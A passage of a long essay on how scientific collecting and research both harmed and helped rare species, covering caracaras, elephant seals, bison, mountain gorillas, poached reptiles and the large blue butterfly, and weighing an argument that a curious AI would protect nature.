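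A goat hunter named Harry Drent caught four caracaras alive around 1898. He wounded one with a shotgun, tied it beside a boulder and lassoed the others when they came to it. He told a newspaper that there had been only seven on the island, and he refused $100 for his four because he hoped the Smithsonian would pay more. Palmer's friend wanted to buy a pair to breed but could not afford the price, which he remembered as $150 a bird. The captive birds died without breeding, and at least one ended up with a taxidermist. Scarcity had made the birds valuable, as it had the great auk, and in this case the price also helped prevent an attempt to breed them in captivity.

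The field collector Rollo Beck landed on the afternoon of 1 December 1900. Eleven caracaras flew towards him. He shot nine and fired at the other two, which got away. Beck later wrote to Abbott that he had seen no others, but the birds were so tame and his visit so short that "I assumed at the time that they must be abundant". Most of the skins went to Rothschild.

Beck's reasoning was reasonable, since a longer search will usually find more birds if eleven turn up in one afternoon. But these birds came to people, as they had come to Drent's captive, so a flock could have gathered from a wide area and made a tiny population look healthy. Abbott thought anyone might have made the same mistake. Beck may not have killed the last caracara, since Recently Extinct Species' *Caracara lutosa Ridgway, 1876a:459* also gives a last record from 1903. Later collectors searched without success.

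### Opposite mistakes

Drent thought he had left three caracaras on the island. Less than three years later, Beck found eleven. Three birds are unlikely to have bred that fast, so Drent had probably missed some. Townsend and Anthony also underestimated how many animals there were, while Beck overestimated.

All of them needed to know what share of the species they were looking at. Townsend and Anthony saw eight seals and behaved as if these were nearly all that existed, when they were probably about 30% of the total. Beck behaved as if the eleven caracaras he saw were a tiny share of the species, when they were probably nearly all of it. The collectors couldn't have worked out the share just from the animals in front of them. They would have had to return in different seasons or search the whole island before shooting.

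Beck could have taken two birds and come back for more if the species turned out to be common, but once he had shot nine, nobody could correct the mistake. His case is also a problem for Musk's argument, which is about what a curious AI would want. A collector who badly wanted caracaras to survive could have made the same mistake, because Beck misjudged how many there were.

The seals survived collectors who were, if anything, more ruthless than Beck, since these men believed they were shooting the last of a species. The most important difference was that many of the seals were thousands of miles away, while the caracaras lived only on Guadalupe and approached the man who shot them. The seals were also lucky that bad weather hid their beach from Townsend in 1884, when he was killing every elephant seal he could find, and that the oil hunters did not return to Guadalupe while the herd was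 at its smallest.

### A rush, then a refuge

Townsend behaved differently in 1911. He killed four seals and took six yearlings alive for the New York Aquarium, mostly choosing animals whose loss would do the herd little harm. He passed up the chance to dissect a nursing pup and a large male's head, out of what he called "due consideration" for the herd. He spent an afternoon watching and photographing the seals, though he had sailors kick some of them to get livelier pictures. He also discovered that newborn pups are black, which he had not learned from the twenty-three seals killed on his first two expeditions, and realised that the "pups" he had described in 1884 were really yearlings.

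But news of the herd put it in danger. Newspapers led people to think a captured elephant seal was worth a fortune, and Anthony writes that fishermen from southern California rushed to the island and killed many seals. The Mexican government then banned the killing. In the winter of 1920–21 a whaler fitted out a ship to take the remaining seals, but searched the Gulf of California, on the wrong side of the peninsula. At about the same time, a fertiliser company wanted to run its plant on the seals for a few days. It asked a scientist at the California Academy of Sciences where they were, but he did not tell the company.

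Anthony returned in July 1922 and saw more than 300 adult males ashore. He guessed that the whole herd was about 1,000, allowing for the females and young he could not see. The figure usually given for that year is about 350, which is close to the number he saw. Mexico made Guadalupe a wildlife refuge at about this time, with heavy penalties for hunting, some twenty years after the caracara died out.

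The seals spread back to California, where their numbers grew by about 17% a year between 1958 and 1987, partly because animals were arriving from Mexico. *Abundance and Distribution of Northern Elephant Seals in California* (Chinn, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest estimate, based on an aerial survey in January 2023: 194,903 seals in the state, with a likely range of 170,000 to 234,000. That is only 4% more than in 2013, so growth there has nearly stopped. With the Mexican colonies included, the species numbers more than 200,000.

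### What the seals lost

Geneticists can use the variety that remains in the seals' DNA to estimate how small the population became. They express this estimate as an *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose variety at the same rate. It is usually much smaller than the number of living animals, because many of them leave no offspring. *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event in the northern elephant seal* (Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the seal's effective population size fell as low as six, which would mean about sixty actual animals if the usual ratio of ten to one applies.

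They also compared a six-generation collapse, covering the period of heavy oil hunting, with a ten-generation collapse that included the lighter hunting that followed. The shorter collapse fitted the DNA better, which suggests that the oil trade caused most of the genetic damage, although such simple models cannot really separate the effects of sealers from those of collectors.

In *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal*, Hoelzel, Gkafas and colleagues (2024) compared 260 modern genomes with 8 historical ones and found that genetic diversity had fallen to about an eighth of its former level. Females that were more inbred weaned fewer pups a year. One dominant male accounted for about 90% of the observed matings in his harem but fathered only 24% of the pups tested. He had no working copy of four out of five genes that affect male fertility, while three other dominant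 males each lacked working copies of only one or two.

Hoffman and colleagues looked for similar effects in 219 seals that a Californian rescue centre had taken in, and found none. Inbred seals were no thinner than the others and no more likely to have died of infection. The studies measured different things, so both may be right. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the collapse may have removed many harmful gene variants, or that some of the seals' diseases died out along with most of the seals.

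A new disease reached northern elephant seals in February 2026, when researchers found dead and convulsing pups at Año Nuevo State Park in California. UC Davis' *Overview of H5N1 Outbreak in Marine Mammals* records that tests confirmed H5N1 bird flu, the first known cases in the species. In 2023 the virus had killed large numbers of southern elephant seals in South America. About 1,350 seals, less than 1% of the Californian population, were still at Año Nuevo when the outbreak began. Births peak in late January and mothers leave about a month after giving birth, so many of the breeding females were probably already at sea.

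## Collectors who became protectors of bison and gorillas

Charles Townsend shot elephant seals in 1892 because he expected somebody else to kill them, and by 1911 he was leaving most of them alone. Two other museum men changed more. William Hornaday of the Smithsonian Institution went to Montana in 1886 to shoot some of the last wild bison, and later led the society that returned bison to the plains. Carl Akeley shot gorillas for the American Museum of Natural History in 1921, then lobbied for a national park to protect them. Musk could reasonably cite both men, since each came to protect a species he had once collected, though by then both had motives besides curiosity.

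### A last chance to collect

Tens of millions of bison once lived on the Great Plains. Hide hunters destroyed the southern herd in the 1870s and the northern one in the early 1880s. Early in 1886 Hornaday, then chief taxidermist of the Smithsonian's National Museum, wrote to people all over the West and concluded that probably fewer than 300 bison remained in the United States. He also checked the museum's collection and found two decent skins, one mounted skeleton and some shabby remains.

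According to Hornaday's *The Extermination of the American Bison* (1889), the head of the Smithsonian, Spencer Baird, then decided to send out a party at once, because perhaps no other museum would get the chance before it was too late. The Smithsonian would also collect for smaller museums, including any that might "come into existence during the next half century". It wanted eighty to a hundred specimens, including skulls, skeletons and twenty to thirty skins.

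This is *salvage collecting*, which means taking specimens of a species because the collector expects it to die out soon. The forecast excused the killing and also raised the number of animals the museum wanted. A museum that thinks a species is common can take a pair and come back if it needs more. If it thinks this is the last chance, it has a reason to take enough for all future museums, so it wants more animals when few are left. Rising prices had a similar effect on the hunting of great auks, but no one at the Smithsonian was seeking a profit.

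In May 1886 Hornaday learned of about thirty-five bison scattered over a thousand square miles of Montana badlands. His party caught a stray calf, shot one bull and took the carcass of another that a cowboy had killed. The animals were shedding their winter coats, which spoiled the skins, so he left the rest alone until autumn. He thought the country was too big for the cowboys on the spring round-up to do the herd serious harm, but he called it "absolutely certain" that people would kill all of these bison within a few months.

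Hornaday came back in September with a student assistant and three cowboys, and between mid-October and early December they killed twenty-two bison. He broke the leg of the largest bull, stopped thirty yards away to study and sketch it while it stood at bay, and then shot it through the lungs. It already had four old bullets in its body. He wrote that he was "delighted with our remarkably good fortune".

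The total came to 25, including the calf, which died in Washington that July. MTPR, Montana's public radio network, reports 44 for the autumn hunt, but Hornaday's own list by age and sex adds up to 25 for the whole year.

### Would the bison have died anyway?

In eight weeks, Hornaday's party killed twenty-two of the roughly thirty-seven bison in those badlands. He expected cowboys to kill the remaining fifteen or so within months, but they killed about a third of them in two years, three in 1887 and two in 1888. Hornaday kept track of the survivors and thought eight or ten were still there at the beginning of 1889.

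Hornaday's longer-term forecast was more accurate. In 1889 he predicted that none of the 85 unprotected bison in the United States would be alive in five years, and hunters seem to have killed the last of them in Colorado in 1897. Hunters pursued them because they were scarce. Taxidermists paid $25 to $50 for a head, and hunters competed for the honour of shooting the last buffalo, which by Hornaday's count about twenty of them had already claimed.

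The argument for salvage collecting requires that nobody can save the species, not just that it will die out without help. Hornaday did not believe the bison were beyond help. He wrote in the same report that the government could "fully and perpetually protect" any species in the country if it chose to. By 1889 the army, which had lent his expedition wagons, mules and soldiers, was guarding about 200 bison in Yellowstone National Park. He estimated that hunters would kill them all within three months if the restrictions ended. That February, the Indian Bureau had issued orders against a planned hunt of twenty-six bison in Wyoming at one congressman's request.

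Hornaday also knew of a way to collect bison without killing them. In May 1888 a rancher named C. J. Jones found thirty-seven in Texas and caught eighteen of them alive, which Hornaday thought was as great as anything ever done in buffalo hunting. Eleven of the eighteen were cows, the same number Hornaday's own party had killed.

"They will die anyway" is also a claim about what other people will do. If five parties each want ten bison from a herd of forty and one party stays home, the other four will still kill all forty. Each party can therefore truthfully say that its own restraint would save nothing, even though the whole herd would live if all five stayed home. The more people accept the argument, the truer its premise becomes, and a hide hunter can use it just as well as a museum. Somebody who wants the herd to survive has to try to stop the other four parties, and Hornaday only started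 doing this once he had his specimens.

### Where the new herds came from

Hornaday needed only six of his bison for the museum's display, which opened in March 1888. He mounted them around an artificial water hole with real Montana soil and grass. MTPR credits the display with helping to start the movement to save the species. That is plausible, since many more people could visit Washington than the badlands, but it is hard to tell how many visitors it won over.

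Hornaday estimated that 1,091 bison were left at the start of 1889. This included about 550 reported in northern Canada. He suspected that those reports were mostly old rumours, but the bison turned out to be real. Apart from the Yellowstone herd, the US government owned two bison. Congress had just voted $200,000 for a National Zoological Park, and Hornaday, its first superintendent, wanted it to breed eight or ten pure bison and keep them from inbreeding. He wrote that the country might thereby "in a small measure, atone for our neglect".

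He meant the neglect of the great herds, and nothing in his account of the hunt suggests that he regretted killing the twenty-five bison. Much of his case for protection was about money and national duty. He estimated that the lost herds were worth perhaps twenty times what conserving them would have cost. He complained that the government now had to feed and clothe nearly 55,000 Native Americans whose tribes had depended on the bison. He cited European governments as an example to follow, and thought that every American had a personal interest in saving the country's threatened animals.

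Hornaday soon left the National Zoo after a quarrel with the Smithsonian's new head. In 1896 he took over the Bronx Zoo in New York, where he exhibited a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in 1906. He helped found the American Bison Society in 1905 and became its president, with Theodore Roosevelt as honorary president. In 1907 the Bronx Zoo sent fifteen bison by train to a reserve in Oklahoma. The society then raised money to stock a new National Bison Range in Montana, mostly with animals from a family ranch.

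Ranchers supplied most of the animals for the recovery. In 1889 Hornaday counted 256 bison in captivity, many of them kept by cattlemen who hoped to cross them with cows to get a hardier breed. He distrusted the cattlemen and feared that in twenty years no stock farm would have a pure bison. He was partly right, since geneticists have found cattle genes in many modern herds. But by 1902 poachers had cut the Yellowstone herd to about two dozen, and the park bought twenty-one more bison from ranchers that year. Without the ranchers' herds, the Bison Society would have had very few bison to work with.

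The hope of profit kept most of the breeding animals alive, and national pride and regret helped to win public money and land. Scientific curiosity led directly to the killing of twenty-five bison, but it probably also helped the species indirectly, by getting Hornaday interested in bison and giving him the material for his display.

### Akeley on the volcanoes

Akeley was the most admired taxidermist of his time, and he was planning a great hall of African animals for the museum in New York. In the last chapter of his memoir *In Brightest Africa* (1923), he calls the hall "a record for the future". This was salvage reasoning again, since he expected the animals to disappear and wanted people to be able to see what they had looked like. In 1921 he went to the Virunga volcanoes, in what was then the Belgian Congo, to collect gorillas for the hall, and his party killed five.

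Akeley found the gorilla nothing like the ferocious monster of travellers' tales. He wrote that he needed all his scientific ardour to keep from feeling like a murderer as he looked at one dead male. He thought it had the face of an amiable giant that would harm nobody except in defence of itself or its friends. In one chapter he asks whether the gorilla is almost a man. He also filmed live gorillas.

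Unlike Hornaday, Akeley felt bad about an animal in front of him, because it reminded him of a person. His scientific ardour helped him go through with the killing anyway. He kept that ardour afterwards but wanted it to take another form. He proposed a sanctuary on the volcanoes, partly so that scientists could study how living gorillas behave, which they could not learn from skins.

Akeley took this plan to scientists and Belgian diplomats, and in April 1925 King Albert of Belgium created Africa's first national park and named it after himself. Albert had toured American national parks in 1919 and was easy to interest. Akeley went back in 1926 to prepare the background for his gorilla display, fell ill, and died on the slopes of Mount Mikeno.

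The park did not stop the gorillas' decline. The zoologist George Schaller estimated that about 450 lived in the Virungas in 1960. Censuses found about 275 in 1971 and about 254 in 1981. Farmers had taken over some of the forest, and snares that poachers set for antelope also caught gorillas. Some gorillas died when people came to steal infants to sell as pets.

### Gorillas with guards and gorillas without

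Research on living gorillas became continuous in 1967, when Dian Fossey set up the Karisoke research station on the Rwandan side of the volcanoes. Researchers there visited the same groups until the gorillas were *habituated*, meaning that they stopped running away and behaved normally with people nearby. Later, park staff habituated more groups so that tourists could see them.

This allowed a comparison, which is rare in conservation. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, used records from 1967 to 2008 to compare habituated gorillas with unhabituated ones in the same forest. All of them got extensive conventional protection. By the end of the period the parks had more than fifty field staff per hundred square kilometres, over twenty times the world average, and patrols were removing more than 1,500 snares a year.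 The habituated groups also had their own guards, who stayed with them all day, and vets who treated them in the forest.

The number of habituated gorillas rose from 30 to 339, but this exaggerates how fast they bred, because field staff habituated another 122 along the way and some gorillas moved between groups. To correct for this, Robbins and colleagues followed the numbers month by month:

Nᵢ = Nᵢ₋₁(1 + r) + Aᵢ

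Here Nᵢ is the number of gorillas in month i, r is the monthly growth rate, and Aᵢ is the number that joined the habituated groups from outside that month minus the number that left. The researchers tried values of r until the sum ended at the true final number, then converted r to a yearly rate. The habituated gorillas had grown by 4.1% a year, while the unhabituated ones had shrunk by 0.7% a year. Over forty-one years, the first rate would multiply a population by about five, and the second would shrink it by a quarter.

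To find out how much of this gap came from the vets' work, Robbins and colleagues recalculated the growth rate as if every treated gorilla had died, and did the same for other causes of death. The vets had carried out 112 treatments, mostly for snare wounds and respiratory disease.

| Gorillas | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Habituated, as observed | 4.1% |
| Habituated, if people had killed none | 4.6% |
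| Habituated, if none had died of respiratory disease | 4.5% |
| Habituated, if all those treated for snares had died | 3.4% |
| Habituated, if all those treated for respiratory disease had died | 3.4% |
| Habituated, if all those treated for anything had died | 2.2% |
| Unhabituated, as observed | −0.7% |

The gap is 4.8 percentage points. Without the vets it would have been 2.9, so they account for at most 1.9 points, or 40%. They probably account for less, since some of the animals they treated would have recovered anyway. In a separate long-run projection, the vets' contribution fell by about half when Robbins and colleagues assumed that only half of the treated animals would have died without treatment.

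Robbins and colleagues credit the guards with most of the rest, but this share is what was left after accounting for other causes. They couldn't measure it directly because nobody watched the unhabituated gorillas closely enough to record how they died. They ruled out some rival explanations. Chance was too small a factor to explain the difference, and females bred no better where food was plentiful. The habituated groups also did better in all five intervals between censuses, so one lucky decade cannot explain the result.

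Still, the habituated groups were not a random sample, and a group near a research station or on a tourist route may have had other advantages. Later censuses also found almost all the growth in habituated groups. But *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*, a study of parasitic worms, notes that growth has also differed between parts of the Virungas, possibly because of the vegetation. The habituated groups' advantage is large and consistent enough that close protection very likely explains much of it, though perhaps not all.

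### How much of this was science?

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of research, because Karisoke's groups and the tourist groups are in the same sample and both had guards and vets. Robbins and colleagues have no figure for gorillas that scientists watched but nobody protected.

Research made the protection possible. Vets can treat a gorilla only if someone notices that it is ill and it lets people come close. Robbins and colleagues say that what researchers learned about the animals was essential to setting up tourism. But Fossey, who had come to study gorillas, began paying for patrols because she loved them, not out of curiosity. At the end of 1977 poachers killed Digit, a male she had known for ten years, and she started a fund in his name to fight poaching.

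Tourists have since paid for much of the protection. Nearly 20,000 visited Rwanda's gorillas in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Robbins and colleagues think this income helps explain why the gorillas survived the region's civil wars as well as they did, since the armed groups knew what the animals were worth. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official says tourism income has also helped the population grow more recently, because villages near the parks get a share of it and people there are less inclined to see gorillas as a threat.

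Tourists' curiosity protects gorillas better than museum curators' curiosity does, because a museum can keep one skin for a century, while tourists need live gorillas year after year. Field scientists also need live gorillas for as long as they have questions about behaviour left to answer.

### The cost of being watched

Habituated gorillas, which are used to people, do not run from a person with a gun. People killed 26 of them during the study, 12% of all recorded deaths. Militias shot fifteen, villagers or poachers killed eight, and three died in snares. The caracaras of Guadalupe Island were also unafraid of people and flew towards the man who shot them, but unlike the gorillas, they had no guards.

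Disease is the other danger, because gorillas are related closely enough to humans to catch many of our infections. Vets recorded seventeen outbreaks of respiratory disease in the habituated groups, affecting more than 245 animals. They treated 42, and 36 of those recovered. Sixteen habituated gorillas died of respiratory disease over the whole period, but Robbins and colleagues could not tell whether any had caught it from people. The evidence is better for a 2009 outbreak in Rwanda, in which two gorillas died and both tested positive for a human virus, metapneumovirus.

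Even if people caused all sixteen deaths, the loss was small next to the gain. The deaths reduced the habituated groups' growth from 4.5% to 4.1% a year, but those groups still grew 4.8 percentage points faster than the unhabituated ones. A yearly average is a poor guide to the risk of disease, however, because a new virus could kill a large part of a small population in one season. The groups that people visit every day would probably catch it first. Visitors are supposed to stay at least seven metres away, which is hard when gorillas approach them in thick vegetation. Robbins and colleagues recommend stricter rules for visits and want some groups to stay unhabituated.

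### The newest count

The latest complete figure for mountain gorillas is 1,063, of which 459 live in Bwindi, a separate forest in Uganda, and the rest in the Virungas. Ugandan officials announced this number in autumn 2026, and allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) reported it as a rise. The number is higher than in 1990, but it comes from counts in 2015 and 2018. Xinhua reports that researchers have finished a new census and that preliminary data show growth, but the final results are not out yet.

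The old total may also be a little low. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* puts the Virunga population in 2015 and 2016 at between 639 and 669, which would bring the total to about 1,100. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports in *Artenschutz wirkt! Diese Tiere sind noch da* (2026) that mountain gorillas would already be extinct without conservation. That is hard to prove, but it fits with the fact that even the heavily patrolled unhabituated groups were shrinking.

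The gorillas are now running short of space because farms reach the edge of both forests. According to *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*, a study of stress hormones, groups in some parts of the Virungas meet up to six times as often as they used to. These meetings can turn into fights that kill adult males and infants.

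## Reptiles hunted after scientists described them

Dealers in exotic pets have used published descriptions of new reptiles to find out what to sell and where to catch it. One turtle, which lived on a small Indonesian island, seems to have disappeared from the wild there. A zoologist can describe a new reptile after collecting only one or a few animals, whereas scientists who study mountain gorillas spend years beside them, and guards and vets have followed those scientists into the forest.

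### What a description contains

A species gets its scientific name when somebody publishes a description of it. The author chooses a Latin name, explains how the species differs from its relatives, and picks one specimen, the *type specimen*, to represent it. Authors have usually reported precisely where that specimen came from, the *type locality*, so that other scientists can go back.

A species description is useful to pet collectors too. It explains how to recognise the animal and establishes that it is new, which means few other collectors will own one. It also gives the type locality, which is a good place to send somebody to catch the animal. Botanists had this problem before zoologists did. *Endangered by Research* (Guterman, 2006) reports that Michael Chamberland of the US National Arboretum called the type locality of a desirable plant the "sacrificial locality".

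Scientists can't avoid the problem by leaving species undescribed, because most countries require a scientific name before they can protect a rare species by law, and the government needs to know where the species lives.

### A turtle from one small island

In May 2006 four scientists warned in a letter to *Science* that describing a species could endanger it. Three of them, Bryan Stuart, Anders Rhodin and Lee Grismer, had seen this happen to animals they had described.

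Rhodin described a snake-necked turtle from the shallow lakes and swamps of Roti (also spelled Rote), an island of about 1,200 square kilometres near Timor. A Dutch explorer collected the first specimens in 1891, and for a century zoologists thought they belonged to a widespread New Guinea species. Dealers began exporting the turtles under that species' name in the 1970s, and in 1986 a dealer in the Netherlands was asking about $175 for an adult. When Rhodin surveyed Roti in 1993, the main population was still reasonably healthy, though the trade had begun to affect it, according to *Chelodina mccordi Rhodin 1994* (Rhodin, Ibarrondo and Kuchling, 2008). Most islanders who caught a turtle in a fishing net threw it back because it tasted bad and looked like a snake.

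In 1994 Rhodin published his finding that these turtles were a separate species that lived only on Roti. Collectors now wanted them much more, and by the late 1990s the price had reached $2,000. By 2000 Indonesian traders could no longer find any to sell. A proposal by Indonesia and the United States to restrict the trade, CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II*, says that the species "went from description to near-extinction in 5 years". (CITES is the treaty on international wildlife trade.)

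This is good evidence that the description did harm, because dealers had already sold the same turtle for about twenty years without emptying the lakes. They knew where it lived, but Rhodin's paper gave their customers proof that it was rare. As the turtles ran out, the anthropogenic Allee effect may have pushed the price up further. Farmers were also turning swamps into rice fields, and wetlands were drying out, but these changes were gradual. Rhodin and his coauthors consider the pet trade by far the biggest threat.

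The new name also removed the turtles' legal protection. Indonesian law protected the New Guinea species, and that law covered Roti's turtles while zoologists thought they belonged to it. The new species was on no protected list, so officials could manage it as a fishery, and the government set a catch quota of 450 turtles for 1998 and 1999. Traders declared only 203 exports between 1998 and 2001, but they probably sold more without declaring them. Rhodin had measured 24 adults for his description, and some of his specimens had already come from the pet trade.

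In 2008 Rhodin and his coauthors knew of about four badly depleted populations of the Roti snake-necked turtle. They published the names of the lakes and a map. Nobody seems to have shown that collectors used the map, and people on the island were already catching the few remaining turtles. RZSS's *Rote Island snake-necked turtle* reports that nobody has seen the Roti subspecies in the wild since 2009, despite intensive searches. The Swedish zoo Nordens Ark's *Roti Island snake-necked turtle conservation* says that one known population of a related subspecies survives in East Timor.

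The pet trade had also sent enough turtles abroad to keep the species going. After 1994, keepers in Europe and America realised that nearly all their "New Guinea" turtles were from Roti, and by 2001 they had about 550. Zoos and breeders are now using captive turtles to bring the species back. *It Takes Partners to Save A Species* (Rhodin, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to release 500 captive-bred turtles over ten years, in lakes that the provincial governor had just protected. In 2022 the Bronx Zoo sent 36 young turtles to Singapore for the programme (WCS, *Zoo-Bred Turtles Are Part of Collaborative Effort to Reintroduce the Species*, 2022). In October 2025 Indonesia's forestry minister led the release of 20 turtles at Lake Ledulu on Roti (*Forestry Minister leads release of critically endangered Rote Turtles*).

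### A gecko that dealers already knew

Grismer and two colleagues described *Goniurosaurus luii*, an orange-eyed gecko from southern China, in 1999. Grismer told Guterman that he had wanted to get it "on the books" so that people could protect it. Within months it was selling for $1,500. Scientists who later visited the site told him that somebody had overturned and smashed the rocks, and that the geckos were gone.

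But Lukáš Kratochvíl, an ecologist in Prague, soon wrote to *Science* that people had hunted the gecko heavily for pets and local medicine before 1999, and had probably wiped it out at the type locality by then. Japanese geneticists had already studied specimens from pet dealers. The man who caught the type specimen had learned of the species from commercial gecko collectors.

In their reply, Stuart and Grismer (2006) agreed that the trade began before the description, but said that the American price rose from about $500 to about $1,500 immediately afterward because hobbyists wanted something unique. They added that the $2,000 in their original letter was the price of the turtle, not the gecko, though Courchamp and colleagues still gave a range of $1,500 to $2,000 for both species three months later. The description therefore tripled the price of a gecko that was already hunted, but it may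 not be why the site was emptied.

Hobbyists then learned to breed the gecko, and by 2006 they were selling hundreds of young a year for about $40 each. Kratochvíl thought this had ended the demand for wild geckos. Stuart and Grismer agreed that demand had fallen, but thought the species had suffered badly in the process. But nobody could breed a substitute for a great auk, and the Roti turtle is hard to breed because its hatchlings need live food and easily catch infections. The gecko still lives elsewhere in southern China and in northern Vietnam, and CITES has regulated trade in it since 2019.

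Stuart's own case is better evidence that published locations can lead collectors to a species. In 2002 he described a large, warty salamander from two streams in Laos, and in 2006 he found it for sale online. German and Japanese collectors had hired local people to catch it. Stuart's paper was the only published information about the species, so he feared that the collectors had used it to find the salamander.

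In all three cases, the scientists took few animals, but people with other aims used their findings. This has also happened outside the pet trade. Biologists tracked endangered white sharks off Western Australia to study them, and a government agency used their data to find sharks and kill them. A curious AI could cause harm in the same way if people or other machines could use its discoveries, even if it treated everything it studied gently.

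### How many new species end up for sale

Marshall, Strine and Hughes searched 151 reptile-selling websites in five languages for the names of all 11,050 known reptile species (*Thousands of reptile species threatened by under-regulated global trade*, 2020). After adding CITES trade records and American import records, they found that 3,943 of the species, or 36%, were in trade.

They also checked the 2,437 species that scientists had described since 1999 and found 133 in trade. They could date the first appearance of 92 of these, which came an average of about eight years after the species was described, but eleven species were in trade by the following year.

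A rush like the one for the Roti turtle seems uncommon. Only about one new species in two hundred appeared for sale that quickly, and the search didn't find most new species for sale. Marshall and colleagues warn that they probably missed some, because dealers may still sell a newly separated species under its old name, as they once did with the Roti turtle. Their figures also can't show how many dealers had read the descriptions. *Goniurosaurus luii* was sold in shops before it had a scientific name, and *Using Google Trends to Determine Current, Past, and Future Trends* mentions other species that were well established in the trade before scientists described them.

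But the rare cases can be disastrous, because newly described reptiles tend to have small ranges, and some live on a single hill. Marshall and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that collectors used descriptions to take the entire wild population of at least 21 species. Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017) are more cautious in *Do not publish*, saying that poachers have targeted more than twenty newly described reptiles this way, "potentially leading to extinction in the wild".

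### Should scientists hide the locations?

Lindenmayer and Scheele, two Australian ecologists, wanted biologists to stop publishing exact locations for species at risk from collectors. Poachers once had to look through obscure journals for this information, but much of it is now online. When the ecologists typed the names of some of these reptiles into a search engine, it suggested searches for buying them.

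They had themselves found a rare legless lizard, the pink-tailed worm-lizard, on Australian farms. Their research permits required them to upload its locations to a public government database. Soon afterwards, people trespassed on the farms to look for it and damaged the rocky outcrops where it lives. This upset farmers whose trust the researchers had spent years earning.

They proposed withholding the locations of species worth a lot of money, giving only a broad area where the risk was moderate, and publishing freely where it was low. Scientists would always tell the government the locations. They thought secrecy hinders ecologists less than it hinders scientists who study dangerous germs, because most of a paper on a rare lizard is still useful without the coordinates.

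Andrew Lowe and other scientists and data managers replied in *Science*, and four of them explained their case on the CSIRO blog. They argued that conservationists usually know too little about where threatened species live. In New South Wales alone, more than 150 species had missed out on conservation funding because of this lack of data. They also doubted that secrecy would stop determined collectors, who can get locations from clubs, social media and trading websites. They wanted scientists to put sensitive records in secure databases instead of withholding them.

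In *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits of publishing*, Tulloch, Auerbach and colleagues (2018) searched the scientific literature and found little direct evidence that publishing data had harmed species. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because poachers seldom explain how they found an animal. They did find some cases, including poachers who used published data to collect thousands of South African succulents for European enthusiasts.

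They also gave examples of openness helping. South African scientists published where divers had found coelacanths, large fish that people once thought had died out 60 million years ago. The publicity helped create marine reserves and win more than $6 million for research. Collectors might have paid well for a coelacanth, but the fish live in deep caves, and fishing nets endangered them much more. In the University of Queensland's *Should you share location data of threatened species?* (2018), Tulloch said that Australia's grassland earless dragon, a small lizard, had also gained protection because scientists published data on it.

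Tulloch and colleagues therefore drew up a series of questions for scientists to answer before publishing. The questions cover whether people would collect or disturb the species, whether anything already protects it, and whether the data would help planners. Minderman, Cusack and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Trees for Data Publishing May Exacerbate Conservation Conflict*, objected that the people involved will often disagree about the answers, and that the method could worsen their conflicts.

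The disagreement is narrower than the title *Do not publish* suggests. Both sides would hide the exact location of a gecko that sells for $1,500, and both would publish records of an animal that nobody wants to buy and whose forest is about to be cut down. They mainly disagree about how many species are like the gecko. Marshall and colleagues' figures suggest that most newly described reptiles are not, so hiding locations by default would do more harm than good.

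### Blurred maps and kept secrets

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international network that puts species records online, published guidelines for sensitive species in 2008. It recommended rounding coordinates to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 of a degree (about 110 metres, 1.1 kilometres or 11 kilometres of latitude), depending on the risk, and showing no location for the most threatened species. Some databases also release exact records only to people who get approval, or withhold them for up to two years.

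Publishing a site's location without naming the species can also make sense. Tulloch and colleagues recommend this for *Rafflesia*, the giant parasitic flowers of Malaysia, so that planners know a site is worth protecting without the flowers attracting more visitors. Some journals, such as *Zootaxa*, now accept descriptions of new species that omit where they were found.

The evidence that secrecy works comes from a handful of cases. Since 1994, Australian scientists have kept secret the location of the few dozen wild Wollemi pines, a tree botanists had previously known only from fossils. They blindfolded some of the scientists they took there, and the government restricts visits. But vagueness only delayed the loss of a Mexican cactus, *Ariocarpus bravoanus*, which botanists described in 1992 without saying exactly where it grew. By 2002, poachers had found the site and taken nearly every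 plant. Smugglers were taking earless monitor lizards out of Borneo within a year of a paper that had kept their location vague, according to Serpent Research's *Call to keep secrets on rare species draws reluctant support* (2017).

Secrecy seems more useful when it gives somebody time to arrange protection. After a naturalist found a living population of Australia's night parrot in 2013, only a few people knew where it was. In 2016 the Queensland government closed the site to visitors, and anyone who entered could face prison. Researchers then released recordings of the bird's call, and people used them to find at least three more populations.

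None of these methods would have helped the Roti turtle much. Dealers already knew where to find it, and the news that it lived on only one small island made it valuable. Stuart recommends that scientists delay publishing until they have worked with the government on a law to protect the species. Freek Vonk and Wolfgang Wüster, two snake researchers, pointed out in *Science* in 2006 that such a law applies only in the country that passes it. Brazil protected a viper that lives on a single island of 43 hectares, but anyone who smuggled one to Europe could sell it there legally. Vonk and Wüster wanted scientists to start the process of listing a vulnerable species with CITES while still preparing its description.

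Marshall and colleagues would go further and ban international trade in every reptile until somebody shows that the trade is sustainable. This would give a new species legal protection from the day it was named, but customs officers would still have to recognise it, and some traders already pass off wild reptiles as captive-bred.

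## The large blue butterfly and the research that brought it back

The large blue butterfly was always scarce in Britain. Collectors prized it, and most people who noticed its decline blamed them. Conservationists spent about forty years trying to keep collectors away, but the butterfly died out in Britain in 1979. By then the ecologist Jeremy Thomas had found that the main problem was grass a centimetre or two too long. He was too late to save the British butterflies, but conservationists used what he had learned to start new colonies with butterflies from Sweden.

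### Reserves that did not help

Nearly all early knowledge of the large blue in Britain came from collectors, according to the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Large Blue Butterfly*. They wanted to rear perfect specimens at home, but the caterpillars always died at about three weeks old. In the early 1900s three butterfly experts, Purefoy, Frohawk and Chapman, found out why. At that age the caterpillars leave their plant, and red ants carry them underground, where the caterpillars eat ant grubs. The discovery did not help the butterfly, nor did it give collectors their specimens, since ant nests were hard to keep in captivity.

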